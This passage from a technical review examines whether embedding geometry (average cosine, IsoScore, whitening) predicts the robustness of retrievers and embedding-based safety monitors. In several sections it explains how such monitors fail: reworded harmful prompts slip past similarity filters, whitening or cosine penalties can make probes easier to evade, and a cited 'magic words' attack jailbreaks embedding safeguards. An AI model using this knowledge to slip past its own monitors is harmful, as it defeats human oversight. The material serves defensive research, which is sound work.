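Li and colleagues do not report correlations adjusted for clean accuracy, but some arithmetic shows how little room seven encoders leave for such an adjustment. Suppose the correlation between clean score and loss is −0.9 across all seven. Average cosine has a correlation of 0.91 with the same loss. Two predictors that follow the same outcome so closely must also follow each other, and here their correlation has to lie between −0.64 and −1. The partial correlation, which measures how well average cosine predicts loss among encoders with equal clean scores,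 is

(r_gl − r_gc·r_cl)/√((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_cl²)),

where g stands for the geometric measure, l for the loss and c for the clean score. If the two predictors have a correlation of −0.9, this gives (0.91 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0.53. With seven encoders, the 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.94. The data would then be compatible with average cosine adding a great deal, adding nothing, or pointing the wrong way.

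The results for manipulated documents raise the same doubt. Average cosine significantly predicted vulnerability only on MS MARCO. With 50 manipulated documents, clean accuracy also correlated most strongly with vulnerability there (−0.67), but hardly at all on NQ (−0.19) or HotpotQA (0.07).

Work by a different team gives a more general reason to expect average cosine and quality to be related. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the average cosine distance between hidden states, which is one minus their average cosine similarity. Across Llama, Qwen and other model families, models with a larger average distance predicted text better. The study used hidden states of language models rather than finished embeddings, but if the pattern carries over, a high average cosine may partly be a sign of a weaker model.

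Training differs between the encoders too. Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed both have about eight billion parameters and a Qwen3 backbone, but on MS MARCO ReasonEmbed lost more than twice as much from misspelling. Size cannot explain that gap, so it probably comes from how their developers trained them. That training could also have changed the average cosine. GTE, the steadiest encoder overall, never returned a manipulated document among its top 20 results, but its developers have not published its training details.

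Within a single family, larger encoders seem more robust. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On NQ, the loss from misspelling fell from 17.4% for the smallest to 10.1% for the largest. On HotpotQA, manipulated documents reached the top 20 for 25.1% of queries with the smallest and 11.0% with the largest. The trend was weaker for paraphrases and swapped words, and on NQ the 4-billion-parameter model resisted manipulated documents slightly better than the largest. Clean accuracy also rises with size in this family, so its effect cannot be separated from that of size using only three models.

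A small loss can also accompany poor performance. *PTEB* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a language model rewords the test sentences before an encoder scores their similarity. Every encoder did worse on reworded sentences. In the Qwen3 family, the score after rewording rose with model size, from 77.2 to 78.7 to 79.9. Embeddinggemma-300m had the smallest drop, so it would look like the best choice by relative loss alone, but it was the only encoder that failed to beat the baseline encoder.

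Li and colleagues conclude that average cosine is more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target, since lowering it through training did not consistently improve robustness. Their data support testing an encoder more thoroughly when its average cosine is high, though on MS MARCO a low clean score would also have been a reason to do so.

### Label-aware measures and steering

A much larger comparison of encoders suggests that a useful geometric measure must account for the task. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) studied up to 69 sentence encoders to find out which ones can be steered, meaning that adding a vector to their internal representations changes their behaviour. The tests used sentiment and inference tasks, not retrieval or safety tasks.

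For each encoder, Raju trained a linear probe on the embeddings and took the unit vector ŵ in the direction of the probe's weights. Raju then added αŵ to every test embedding, with α ranging from −2 to 2, and recorded the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. An encoder counts as steerable if that fall is large. Raju computed the geometric measures on separate texts, so overlap between the samples cannot explain the results.

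The main measure, supervised Shesha, is the rank correlation, across pairs of sentences, between the cosine distance of their embeddings and the distance between their labels. The label distance is 0 for two sentences in the same class and 1 for two sentences in different classes. For example, two positive and two negative sentences form six pairs, two with a label distance of 0 and four with a label distance of 1. Supervised Shesha is high when the embeddings of sentences from different classes are consistently further apart than those of sentences from the same class.

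The label-free version randomly splits the embedding dimensions into two halves, computes the distance between every pair of texts using each half, and correlates the two sets of distances. A high value means that the arrangement of texts doesn't depend on a few dimensions. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and steerability across encoders. The generated sentences come from a simple template grammar, SST-2 consists of film reviews, and the MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

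| Measure | Generated sentences (69 encoders) | SST-2 (35 encoders) | MNLI (35 encoders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aware stability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher ratio | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Silhouette | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Anisotropy | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Label-free stability | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

All three measures that use labels predicted steerability well on film reviews, while anisotropy predicted it weakly and label-free stability barely predicted it. (Raju gives the label-free value for MNLI as 0.22 in one place and 0.35 in another; neither is significant.) Sentiment is one of the main things that varies in the generated sentences, so a measure of the whole space also captures the task. In real text, it is only one source of variation among many, and the same is presumably true of harmfulness in ordinary traffic.

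For a monitor, however, steerability would be closer to the opposite of robustness. It means that a push along the probe's direction has a large effect, which is useful to someone steering a model but is what a monitor's operator wants to avoid. Taken at face value, Raju's result would mean that encoders with better-organised classes are more fragile.

That reading would be a mistake, because how much accuracy a probe can lose depends on how accurate it was to begin with. The push moves every text the same way, whatever its class, so a long enough push puts all texts on one side of the boundary. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy is then 50%. A probe that starts at 90% can therefore lose 40 points, while one that starts at 60% can lose only 10. Encoders that separate the classes well can lose more, so some correlation with measures of class structure is built in. The effect of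 a push also depends on the scale of the embeddings, since a push of length 2 is very large for embeddings of length 1 and small for embeddings of length 20.

Raju checked whether label-aware stability adds predictive information beyond class separability. Holding the Fisher ratio and the silhouette score constant reduced its correlations to between 0.62 and 0.76, which is still substantial. These two measures are only proxies for the probe's clean accuracy, and Raju does not report an adjustment for accuracy itself. However, encoders specialised for retrieval often classified well but responded little to steering, which suggests that accuracy is not the whole explanation.

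Another limit is that most of the measured steerability on MNLI, the hardest task, is a response to a push in any direction. On MNLI, a push along the probe's direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as a push in a random control direction, compared with 2.7 times on film reviews and 10.8 times on the generated sentences.

Label-free comparisons worked much better for detecting changes that had already happened. Raju added increasing amounts of noise to the embeddings of 26 encoders and compared the pairwise distances before and after. The shift in distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the fall in accuracy on film reviews, and two established measures of similarity between representations did equally well. An operator could use such a measure to detect that an encoder has changed, but it requires the altered embeddings, so it can't predict which encoder will be fragile.

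### Geometric stability in image networks

Even measuring how far an attack moves a network's representations may not show how much accuracy the network loses. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 were trained to resist one of three kinds of adversarial change at one of five strengths, with three networks for each combination.

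The researchers passed the same 1,000 test images through every network, with and without the adversarial change, and projected the activations of the last hidden layer into three dimensions. They measured how far the change moved each image relative to the typical distance between images. They also counted how often the original image was among the ten nearest neighbours of its altered version.

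One group of networks lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained against, and so seemed the most robust. But averaged over all three kinds of attack, its representations moved furthest at the three greatest strengths, so it ranked last by geometry. At the greatest strength, they moved an average of 0.233 of the typical distance, and only 30% of the altered images still had their original among their ten nearest neighbours.

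The reversal came largely from an unfair comparison of accuracy. At the same nominal strength, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under one attack but only 5.5 under the attack that the apparently best group had trained against. That group had simply faced an easier test. When Ismalej and colleagues applied the harder attack to all the networks at its greatest strength, geometry and accuracy agreed on the order:

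| Training | Loss of accuracy | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Against the harder attack | 0.326 | 0.206 |
| Against the easier attack | 0.721 | 0.300 |
| Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.414 |

The two measures agreed much less on the size of the benefit. Training against the easier attack reduced movement about 55% as much as training against the harder one, but it reduced the loss of accuracy only about 25% as much. This fits the geometry of margins, since a representation can move far without crossing the decision boundary or cross it after moving only slightly.

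The networks were tiny and the task was very simple, and movement in a three-dimensional projection can differ from movement in the original space. Computing the measures also requires the attack, so they describe its effect rather than predict it. The study's most useful lesson for comparing monitors is that every monitor must face the same changes at the same strength. If the attack is instead tailored to each encoder, the results may reflect how strong each attack was.

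### From retrieval to safety monitors

The retrieval correlations should carry over best to similarity filters, since misspelling a query or a harmful prompt moves its embedding relative to stored vectors. If crowded encoders do react more strongly to spelling and word choice, this sensitivity should also affect filters.

A retriever only has to put documents in the right order, while a filter compares a cosine with a fixed threshold. Suppose a query has cosines of 0.84, 0.76 and 0.70 with three stored texts, and a misspelling lowers each by 0.08. The order stays the same, so nDCG@10 does not change. But a filter with a threshold of 0.80 flags the original and misses the misspelled version, whose highest cosine is 0.76. Conversely, if a change swaps the order of two stored texts that both stay above the threshold, a retriever's score may fall while the filter's decision remains the same.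 A correlation with loss of ranking quality therefore can't be converted into a correlation with missed harmful texts.

The kind of change matters even more. Average cosine predicted losses from misspellings and synonyms but did not consistently predict losses from paraphrases. In API7's test, filters performed worst on texts with the same goal but unrelated wording. Li and colleagues' correlations don't cover rewording that distant, because their paraphrases were meant to keep the query's meaning. Their queries were also short. A misspelled word changes a six-word search much more than it changes a harmful prompt of several hundred words, so surface changes may affect monitors less.

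The results for manipulated documents apply least to filters, because a text has to score low, not high, to evade one. The closest equivalent to a manipulated document is a text that causes a filter to raise false alarms.

A single number for an encoder also can't explain why one monitor resists some changes and not others. At its default threshold, the Reflex-Guard monitor of Ahmed and colleagues missed every prompt in one family of disguised requests (average harm probability 0.05) but caught all 60 in another (0.79). Both results used the same encoder and classifier, so the average cosine, the IsoScore and the separability of the training data were identical. These measures could at most predict which of several monitors does better against a given kind of change.

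Even the geometry measured for one use of an encoder may not hold for another. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studied encoders that take a written instruction describing the task. It argues that the best level of isotropy depends on the task and that recent encoders adjust their embeddings accordingly. Li and colleagues measured isotropy on collections of documents prepared for search. An operator who runs the same encoder with a different instruction, or on chat messages instead of documents, should measure isotropy again in that setting.

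There is little reason to expect the retrieval correlations to hold for linear probes, which can ignore a shared mean or a dominant direction. Raju's results are more relevant because they concern linear probes on frozen embeddings, and they favor measures that use labels. It is unknown whether such a measure predicts evasion. To find out, researchers would have to replace the uniform push with actual rewordings of harmful texts and record how many the probe misses at a fixed false positive rate.

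## Experiments that change the geometry

Encoders with a high average cosine tended to lose more accuracy on misspelled queries, but they also differed in training, size and accuracy on unaltered text. An experiment can isolate geometry by changing it in a single encoder. Researchers do this either by transforming finished embeddings (an isotropy correction) or by adding a penalty during training. Most of them measured ordinary performance on similarity, retrieval or classification tasks. Few measured performance on altered or shifted text, and only one study in this section tested safeguards.

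### Ways to even out a space

All the corrections to finished embeddings start by estimating the mean μ from a sample of texts. Mean removal with renormalisation subtracts μ from an embedding z and rescales the result to length one, giving z′ = (z − μ)/‖z − μ‖. A variant subtracts only the projection of z onto the direction of μ before rescaling. Ren and colleagues showed that errors in the estimated length of μ hardly affect this variant, and it gave better retrieval results than plain subtraction on 35 of their 38 encoders.

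In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the mean from fixed word vectors, computed the principal components of the centred vectors, and projected out the first D of them. Their rule of thumb is D ≈ d/100 for vectors with d dimensions, or about three directions for 300-dimensional vectors. Dimensionality reduction usually does the opposite, discarding the directions with the least variance. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to word vectors taken from language models.

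Standardisation divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Because it treats the coordinates separately, it can leave in place a dominant direction that runs diagonally across them. Whitening first rotates the centred embedding onto the principal components, then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. This gives z′ = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(z − μ), where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ holds their variances. The covariance matrix of the whitened sample is the identity, so the sample's IsoScore is 1. Versions of whitening differ only by a final rotation, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

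The table shows what these corrections do to the four embeddings used earlier, (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 2).

| Correction | Average cosine of the six pairs | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Mean removal alone | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Mean removal with renormalisation | −0.33 | 1 |
| Standardisation | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whitening | −0.33 | 1 |

Standardisation leaves the IsoScore at 0.22 because both coordinates already have the same variance. Renormalisation raises the score to 1 only because the four centred vectors happen to point in four evenly spaced directions. Removing the top component would leave only one dimension here, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing it usually makes the variance more even.

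The cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues changes the encoder itself by adding a multiple of (1/M²) Σ x̂ᵢ·x̂ⱼ to the training loss, where the sum runs over all pairs of different embeddings in a batch of M, each rescaled to length one. This sum equals ‖m‖² − 1/M, where m is the mean of the rescaled embeddings. The penalty therefore pushes m towards zero but does not directly penalize uneven variance.

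In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) confirmed this on three language models that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. With the cosine penalty, the IsoScore of the last layer was still only 0.004 to 0.007. They proposed a penalty of λ(1 − IsoScore), which pushes the model towards isotropy if λ is positive and away from it if λ is negative. IsoScore comes out too low when a batch has fewer vectors than dimensions, so they blended each batch's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample.

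### What a correction cannot change

Standardisation and whitening both have the form z′ = M(z − μ), where M is an invertible matrix as long as every direction has some variance. Suppose a linear monitor on the original embeddings has weights w and offset b. A monitor on the corrected embeddings can use the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and the offset b′ = b + w·μ. Its score is then

w′·M(z − μ) + b′ = w·(z − μ) + b + w·μ = w·z + b.

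Both monitors give every text the same score, whether or not someone has reworded it, so they also have the same evasion rate.

For example, the probe used earlier has w = (3, 4) and b = −10. If we whiten using the four embeddings above, its weights become (7.42, −0.35) and its offset becomes 14.5. The embedding (2, 3) moves to (−0.94, −1.41), and its score is still 8. The embedding's margin falls from 1.6 to 1.08, but the text is no easier to disguise, because whitening also rescales every change that rewording can make to the embedding. Margins measured before and after a correction are therefore not comparable.

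Retraining a linear classifier on whitened embeddings doesn't change its decisions if it has no penalty on its weights and training reaches a unique best solution. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, state this for least-squares classifiers with more training examples than dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to corrections that discard information by removing components, or to renormalisation, which isn't linear.

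### How a correction can still matter

Most classifiers do penalize large weights, and whitening changes which rules the penalty discourages. In the earlier two-feature example, the variances within each class were 1 and 0.01, the class means differed by (1, 0.2), and the most accurate rule had weights (1, 20). A penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights keeps the second weight small in a least-squares classifier, whose weights are then proportional to (1, 2). This classifier's AUC is 0.83, and each class mean lies 0.31 from its boundary.

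After whitening, the optimal rule no longer requires a large weight on the low-variance feature, so the probe can learn it under the same penalty. The AUC rises to 0.94, but in the original space the class means lie only 0.125 from the boundary. Whitening can therefore make a regularised probe more accurate but also easier to evade if rewording can move embeddings along the low-variance direction.

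Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Wadia and colleagues show that if gradient descent on a least-squares problem starts with all weights at zero, then after time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the best weight along a direction with variance λ. At t = 3, the classifier has learned 95% of the best weight along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along a direction with variance 0.01. Whitening makes it learn both at the same rate, so if the low-variance directions are mostly noise, it fits the noise as quickly as the signal.

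Whitening also requires an estimate of every variance, and small samples give bad estimates. If all the true variances are 1 and the sample has twice as many texts as dimensions, the estimates range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and whitening stretches new texts more than threefold along the direction with the smallest estimate. If the sample has no more texts than dimensions, all the whitened training examples are equally far from one another, so their distances no longer show which texts are similar. In Wadia and colleagues' experiments on images, classifiers did no better than chance when the dataset was that small and the training and test images were whitened together. Their theory predicts little harm when examples far outnumber dimensions, but a gap of 20% remained for one type of network with about ten times as many examples as dimensions.

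Similarity filters have no weights to readjust, so whitening changes their decisions directly. Suppose harmful and safe texts are equally common in a 384-dimensional space, each class has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the class means lie 10 apart. The direction between the means then has a total variance of 26, and the IsoScore is 0.41. A filter that subtracts the overall mean and scores texts by their cosine similarity to one stored harmful example has an AUC of 0.95. Whitening raises the IsoScore to 1, but the filter's AUC falls to 0.53 because the direction that separates the classes now has the same variance as the other 383. A linear classifier would still separate the classes almost perfectly. Whitening improves the filter if the direction with the most variance carries something irrelevant, such as text length, because shrinking it removes noise from the cosines.

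Such changes also occur in real embeddings. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examines a test for social bias that compares how close two sets of words are to two sets of attributes. The test is not a safety monitor, but it also depends on cosines. Across seven models, whitening raised some bias scores and lowered others. Two of GPT-2's scores changed sign, one from −0.58 to 0.69.

### The cosine-penalty experiment

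Li and colleagues tested directly whether a high average cosine makes a retrieval model fragile. They used the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B mentioned earlier, fine-tuned on MS MARCO with and without a cosine penalty on the document embeddings. The penalty cut the average cosine from 0.801 to 0.139 without changing retrieval quality. When they altered the queries in the same five ways as in their comparison of encoders, the version with the lower average cosine was not consistently more robust.

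The result is easy to explain if the penalty mostly moved the mean, as Rudman and Eickhoff's results suggest. Removing a component that all texts share equally doesn't change the order of the cosines. A retriever then returns the same documents for both the original query and the misspelled one, so its accuracy and the accuracy it loses to misspellings stay the same. Li and colleagues report only the average cosine for this experiment, so we don't know whether the penalty also changed how evenly the variance was spread.

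The experiment is good evidence that lowering average cosine is not enough to make an encoder robust, at least in this model. Other geometric properties could still cause fragility. The experiment used one small model and a single round of fine-tuning, which adjusted only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues give no separate figures for the five changes, so a loss on paraphrases could have offset a modest gain on misspellings, where the correlation across encoders was among the strongest. They also did not test manipulated documents. In a second experiment, they gave the same model attention in both directions, as in GTE, their most stable encoder. This brought no consistent gain either, though they note that such a conversion may need much more training.

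Such a penalty could make a similarity filter less effective if the operator kept the old threshold. If the penalty only removed part of a shared component, a threshold of 0.85 would be as strict as 0.965 on the original embeddings, and the filter would miss many rewordings it used to catch.

### Losses on classification

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, whitened embeddings from eight models and trained classifiers on seven datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment and question type but not safety. They report accuracy losses in every case, of up to 11 points on one dataset of film reviews, but in their full results accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 comparisons and rose by 0.14 points in the other. The largest losses were almost 30 points, such as LLaMA's fall from 90.4% to 60.8% on product reviews.

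Their main classifier was linear, so the loss must come from how they trained it or estimated the whitening, not from a limit on what linear classifiers can do with whitened embeddings. Models with more dimensions lost more, which suggests that the whitening was poorly estimated. The average loss was 2.5 to 4.1 points for the four models with 768 dimensions, 7.2 points for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 13.9 to 15.2 points for the three with 4,096. The product-review dataset has only 3,777 texts, fewer than LLaMA has dimensions. On a dataset of possible paraphrases, whitening reduced every model's score to between 65% and 69%, about what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common answer. The models differ in more than dimension, so this comparison can't prove that poor estimates caused the loss, but an operator who trains a probe on a few thousand examples would face the same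 problem.

Poor estimates of the mean and covariance can't explain all the losses from whitening. Ren and colleagues estimated both from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, about a hundred or more per dimension, and applied several corrections to five encoders. The table shows the change in average score on their general benchmark, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of mean | Mean removal alone | Mean direction removed, renormalised | Top component removed, renormalised | Whitening |
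|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening hurt all five encoders. It hurt e5-large-instruct most, although the milder corrections helped that encoder. One likely reason is that whitening gives directions that carry little meaning as much influence on cosines as the useful ones, as in the 384-dimensional example. Another is that Wikipedia sentences may vary along different directions from the benchmark's texts. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

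Mean removal did little unless Ren and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings. Cosine ignores length, so rescaling can't affect tasks that score texts by cosine. Its benefit must come from other tasks, probably those that train a classifier. For e5-large-instruct, removing the mean leaves a total variance of about 0.28, and rescaling raises it to about 1. The same penalty on the weights then constrains the classifier less, so an operator might get much of the gain by weakening the penalty instead. Across all 38 encoders, removing the mean direction also helped classification more reliably than other tasks, with clear gains on 29 encoders and no clear losses.

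The mean also depends on how the operator uses the encoder. For one e5 model, the mean of texts in ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the English mean. Adding a classification instruction to the input changed the mean more, and the new mean had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original. If a monitor uses an instruction, its operator should estimate the mean from texts with the same instruction.

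### The conflict between isotropy and clusters

The conflict that Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh describe in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* rests on an argument with three steps:

1. For well-separated clusters, the distances between texts with different labels must be large and the distances between texts with the same label small.
2. For isotropy, they argue, all distances must be large, including those between texts with the same label.
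3. A linear classifier scores a text d against a class vector c by d·c = ½(‖d‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖d − c‖²). For vectors of fixed length, the score rises as the text approaches its class vector, so training should pull each class together.

If all three steps held, only a dataset in which no two texts shared a label could fully satisfy both demands. The second step is the weak one. IsoScore depends on the cosine between the list of variances V and a list of ones, which is ΣVᵢ/(√n‖V‖) in n dimensions. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh keep the numerator, which grows with all the distances, but drop ‖V‖ from the denominator. With ‖V‖ included, doubling every distance leaves IsoScore unchanged, because the score depends only on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A dataset can therefore be both clustered and isotropic, as in the earlier example of four clusters at the corners of a square.

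A weaker version of the conflict does hold for two classes, where larger margins come with a lower IsoScore because more of the variance lies between the classes. In the 384-dimensional example, the IsoScore falls from 0.96 when the class means lie 4 apart to below 0.01 when they lie 40 apart. This makes IsoScore harder to use as a warning sign, because a very low score could come from an encoder that separates harmful and safe texts unusually well or from one dominated by something irrelevant.

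Rudman and Eickhoff's fine-tuning experiments also suggest that some unevenness helps. They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives on nine language tasks, most of them classification and none about safety. Pushing the models away from isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, did worse in five and tied in one. The gains were small, at most 1.2 points and usually less than one. Some of them may come from extra tuning, since they chose among several strengths and directions for their penalty, while ordinary fine-tuning had no such setting. But pushing the models towards isotropy tended to lower performance, which extra tuning would not explain. Fine-tuning could change every layer of these models, unlike training a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, and the experiments did not test altered text.

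### Gains on similarity and retrieval tasks

Isotropy corrections became popular because they improve performance on tasks that rank texts by cosine. Mu and Viswanath improved the match between word vectors and human judgements of similarity by about 2% on average. For sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, the improvement was about 4% over 21 datasets. Their correction also helped text classifiers in 34 of 40 tests, by an average of 2.85%. Those classifiers were neural networks that processed sequences of word vectors, so the result is weak evidence about a linear probe on a finished embedding.

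Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, found similar gains for sentence embeddings from language models. They averaged token vectors from the first and last layers and compared the cosines of sentence pairs with human ratings. Whitening raised the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, from 63.0 to 67.8 for BERT and from 59.5 to 67.7 for RoBERTa. For LaBSE, which its developers trained to give translations of the same sentence similar embeddings, the correlation rose only from 71.6 to 71.7. On one of the seven datasets, whitening lowered the correlation for all four models tested, by 1.2 to 5.5 points.

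Forooghi and colleagues repeated the similarity test on newer models. Whitening again helped BERT and also LLaMA, but it hurt the OpenAI embeddings and generally did not help models trained to produce sentence embeddings. This fits Parupudi's finding that cosine works poorly mainly on crowded encoders, most of which are plain language models. Whitening might therefore improve a similarity filter built on averaged hidden states, but probably not one built on an encoder already trained for similarity.

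*Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) describes a classifier closer in design to a similarity filter. It weights a few labelled examples by their similarity to the new one. Removing the mean embedding improved its accuracy on every dataset, but the datasets were tables, not harmful texts.

The best evidence that a correction can help when the data shift comes from retrieval. Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, applied whitening and normalizing flows to two retrieval models based on BERT. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network, trained here to map the embeddings to a standard Gaussian distribution. For one of the models, ColBERT, whitening cut the average cosine between token vectors on MS MARCO from 0.223 to 0.009 and raised nDCG@10 from 0.590 to 0.630. When they trained ColBERT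 on one collection and tested it on another, the corrections raised scores by 5% to 25%.

These higher scores don't necessarily mean smaller losses from the shift, but one case allows a comparison of the losses. On a collection of news articles, ColBERT scored 0.402 after training on that collection and 0.343 after training on MS MARCO, a gap of 15%. With a normalizing flow, the scores were 0.412 and 0.429, so the gap disappeared. Jung and colleagues singled out this case because the result was surprising, so it may overstate the usual benefit. They also did not test misspelled or paraphrased queries. Their result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because whitening and flows change the shape of the space, while a cosine penalty may only move its centre.

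### Mean removal as a defence

One result from safety suggests that correcting the geometry can reduce fragility. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that mean removal with renormalisation restored much of the AUC that embedding-based safeguards had lost under deliberate manipulation, while standardisation did little. This difference is expected for linear classifiers, because a retrained classifier can keep its old decisions after standardisation but not after renormalisation. The test used the encoder sentence-t5-base, for which Ren and colleagues found that removing the mean clearly lowered retrieval quality. An operator considering this defence should therefore check whether it worsens performance on unaltered text, and whether it still works against an adversary who knows about it.

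## Tests that keep the encoder and change the decision rule

Average cosine similarity, IsoScore and norm variance describe an encoder, so they can't explain why one monitor fails more often than another that uses the same encoder. Two 2026 studies compared several decision rules on the same vectors. Kadadekar tested safety monitors of a model's answers, and Sim and Park tested safety monitors of prompts. Neither study measured evasion, because nobody had reworded the texts to get past these particular monitors.

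### Why safe examples alone don't show which way safety lies

Kadadekar examined the rule behind the sleeper-agent detector described earlier, which scores an answer by its cosine similarity to the mean embedding of safe answers. Let all embeddings have length one, and let μₛ and μₕ be the means of safe and harmful answers. An answer z gets the score z·μₛ/‖μₛ‖. The average score of safe answers minus the average score of harmful ones is then

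(‖μₛ‖² − μₕ·μₛ)/‖μₛ‖,

and the rule points the right way on average only if this gap is positive. Kadadekar proved that safe examples can't reveal its sign:

1. Let e be the unit vector in the direction of the safe mean, and let a be the safe mean's length, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Suppose every harmful embedding is either e or −e, with probabilities (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2. The harmful mean is then b·e, and the gap is a − b.
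3. The number b can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If it is smaller than a, the gap is positive, and if it is larger than a, the gap is negative.
4. The safe embeddings are identical in both cases, so no number of safe examples can show which case holds.

If the safe mean has length 0.6, for example, a harmful mean of length 0.4 in the same direction gives a gap of 0.2, while one of length 0.8 gives a gap of −0.2, so harmful answers look safer than safe ones. The two-point distribution is artificial, but the gap is negative whenever harmful answers project further onto the safe mean than safe answers do. That can easily happen because safe and harmful answers to the same question share a topic, so their means point in nearly the same direction.

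Harmful examples solve the problem by allowing the score z·(μₛ − μₕ), where μₛ and μₕ are the mean embeddings of safe and harmful examples. The average safe score minus the average harmful score is then ‖μₛ − μₕ‖², which can't be negative, although this doesn't guarantee any particular AUC. In principle, unlabelled traffic can replace the harmful examples. If a share π of the traffic is harmful and its mean embedding is m, then μₛ − m = π(μₛ − μₕ), which has the same direction as μₛ − μₕ.

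The proof covers only similarity to a single mean. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies monitors that, according to Kadadekar, fit a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of safe conversations. Such a monitor can flag texts that are unusual in any direction, but it would also fail if harmful texts lay where safe texts are densest.

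### Two mean-based rules on four encoders

Kadadekar tested the rule on three real datasets of answers. People labelled the answers in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and harmful answers, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. The encoders were all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the range of AUC across the four encoders. The rows for length and style don't use embeddings.

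| Rule | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe mean minus harmful mean | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to the safe mean was close to chance on the human-labelled data and clearly worse than chance on Aegis, where unsafe examples tended to be closer to the safe mean than safe ones. It did worse than style features, such as punctuation and word length, with every encoder on every collection. Reversing the score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and an operator with only safe examples couldn't tell whether to reverse it.

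The decision rule affected AUC more than the encoder did. Switching from the safe mean to the difference of means raised AUC by at least 0.055 on BeaverTails, 0.177 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.356 on Aegis. Under either rule, AUC differed between the best and worst encoders by at most 0.036, 0.070 and 0.047 on the same collections. Crowding didn't predict which encoder would do best. The Qwen2.5 models were more crowded, with a cosine of at least 0.997 between the safe and harmful means, compared with 0.825 to 0.967 for the two sentence encoders. With the difference of means, the Qwen2.5 models did better than the sentence encoders on the human-labelled collections and worse on Aegis.

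One geometric quantity, the gap in the formula above, did track the performance of the safe-mean rule. Across the 12 combinations of encoder and collection, its rank correlation with AUC was 0.88, and in 10 of them its sign matched whether AUC was above or below 0.5. But the gap is the difference between the rule's average scores for the two classes, and Kadadekar measured it on the labelled test data, so an operator who could compute it could also compute the AUC.

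Even the better rule, the difference of means, would have to flag more than 70% of safe answers to miss only about 5% of harmful ones. Kadadekar set each threshold on validation data so that the monitor would accept 5% of harmful answers as safe. A monitor that guessed at random would then also accept about 5% of safe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe-mean rule accepted 3.9% to 6.1% of safe answers and the difference of means accepted 15.3% to 26.3%. On Aegis, the safe-mean rule accepted 0.4% to 4.5% and the difference of means accepted 18.9% to 29.1%. On BeaverTails, the difference of means accepted at most 9.5%, and its advantage over the safe-mean rule was small and uncertain.

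These results are lower than many published ones partly because Kadadekar controlled for the prompts by matching them. On BeaverTails, a score computed from the prompt alone reached an AUC of 0.679–0.731 in the full collection but only 0.522–0.548 on the matched data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it fell from 0.741–0.831 to exactly 0.5. Without such matching, a monitor can appear to detect harmful answers when it is detecting dangerous questions. Kadadekar didn't match prompts on Aegis, where the prompt-only score reached 0.621–0.649, so part of the high AUC there may come from the questions.

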